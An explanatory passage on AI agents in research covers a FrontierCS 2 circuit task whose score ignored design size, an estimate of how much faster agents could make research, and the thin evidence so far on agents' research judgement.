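Benchmarks can measure more than routine programming. In *FrontierCS 2*, some agents had good ideas within a fixed question, such as using two checksums to greatly shorten private database lookups. But someone still had to judge what the scores left out. On the task of speeding up a packet-scheduling circuit, the score measured speed but not size. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, but its circuit was the largest of the three that passed and could not serve trees as large as the original design could. Gemini 4 Argon's passing circuit was slower but about the size of the original, and an engineer might well prefer it.

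Agents could speed up research considerably even if they cannot do it alone. Suppose implementing and running experiments takes 60% of a project's time (an invented figure), and agents make that part ten times faster. The project then takes 46% of its former time (40% + 6%), so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the experiments took no time, research could go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still need the other 40% to choose questions and interpret results. A twofold acceleration like the one METR estimated therefore does not require agents that could have written an acceptable paper in the shadow evaluations.

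There is much less evidence about agents' judgement than about their engineering. The shadow evaluations cover two papers, and InnovationEval covers one technique. Newer models have since replaced the main ones tested. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Both teams plan to repeat their tests on more questions, which would show whether judgement is improving as quickly as scores on checkable tasks.
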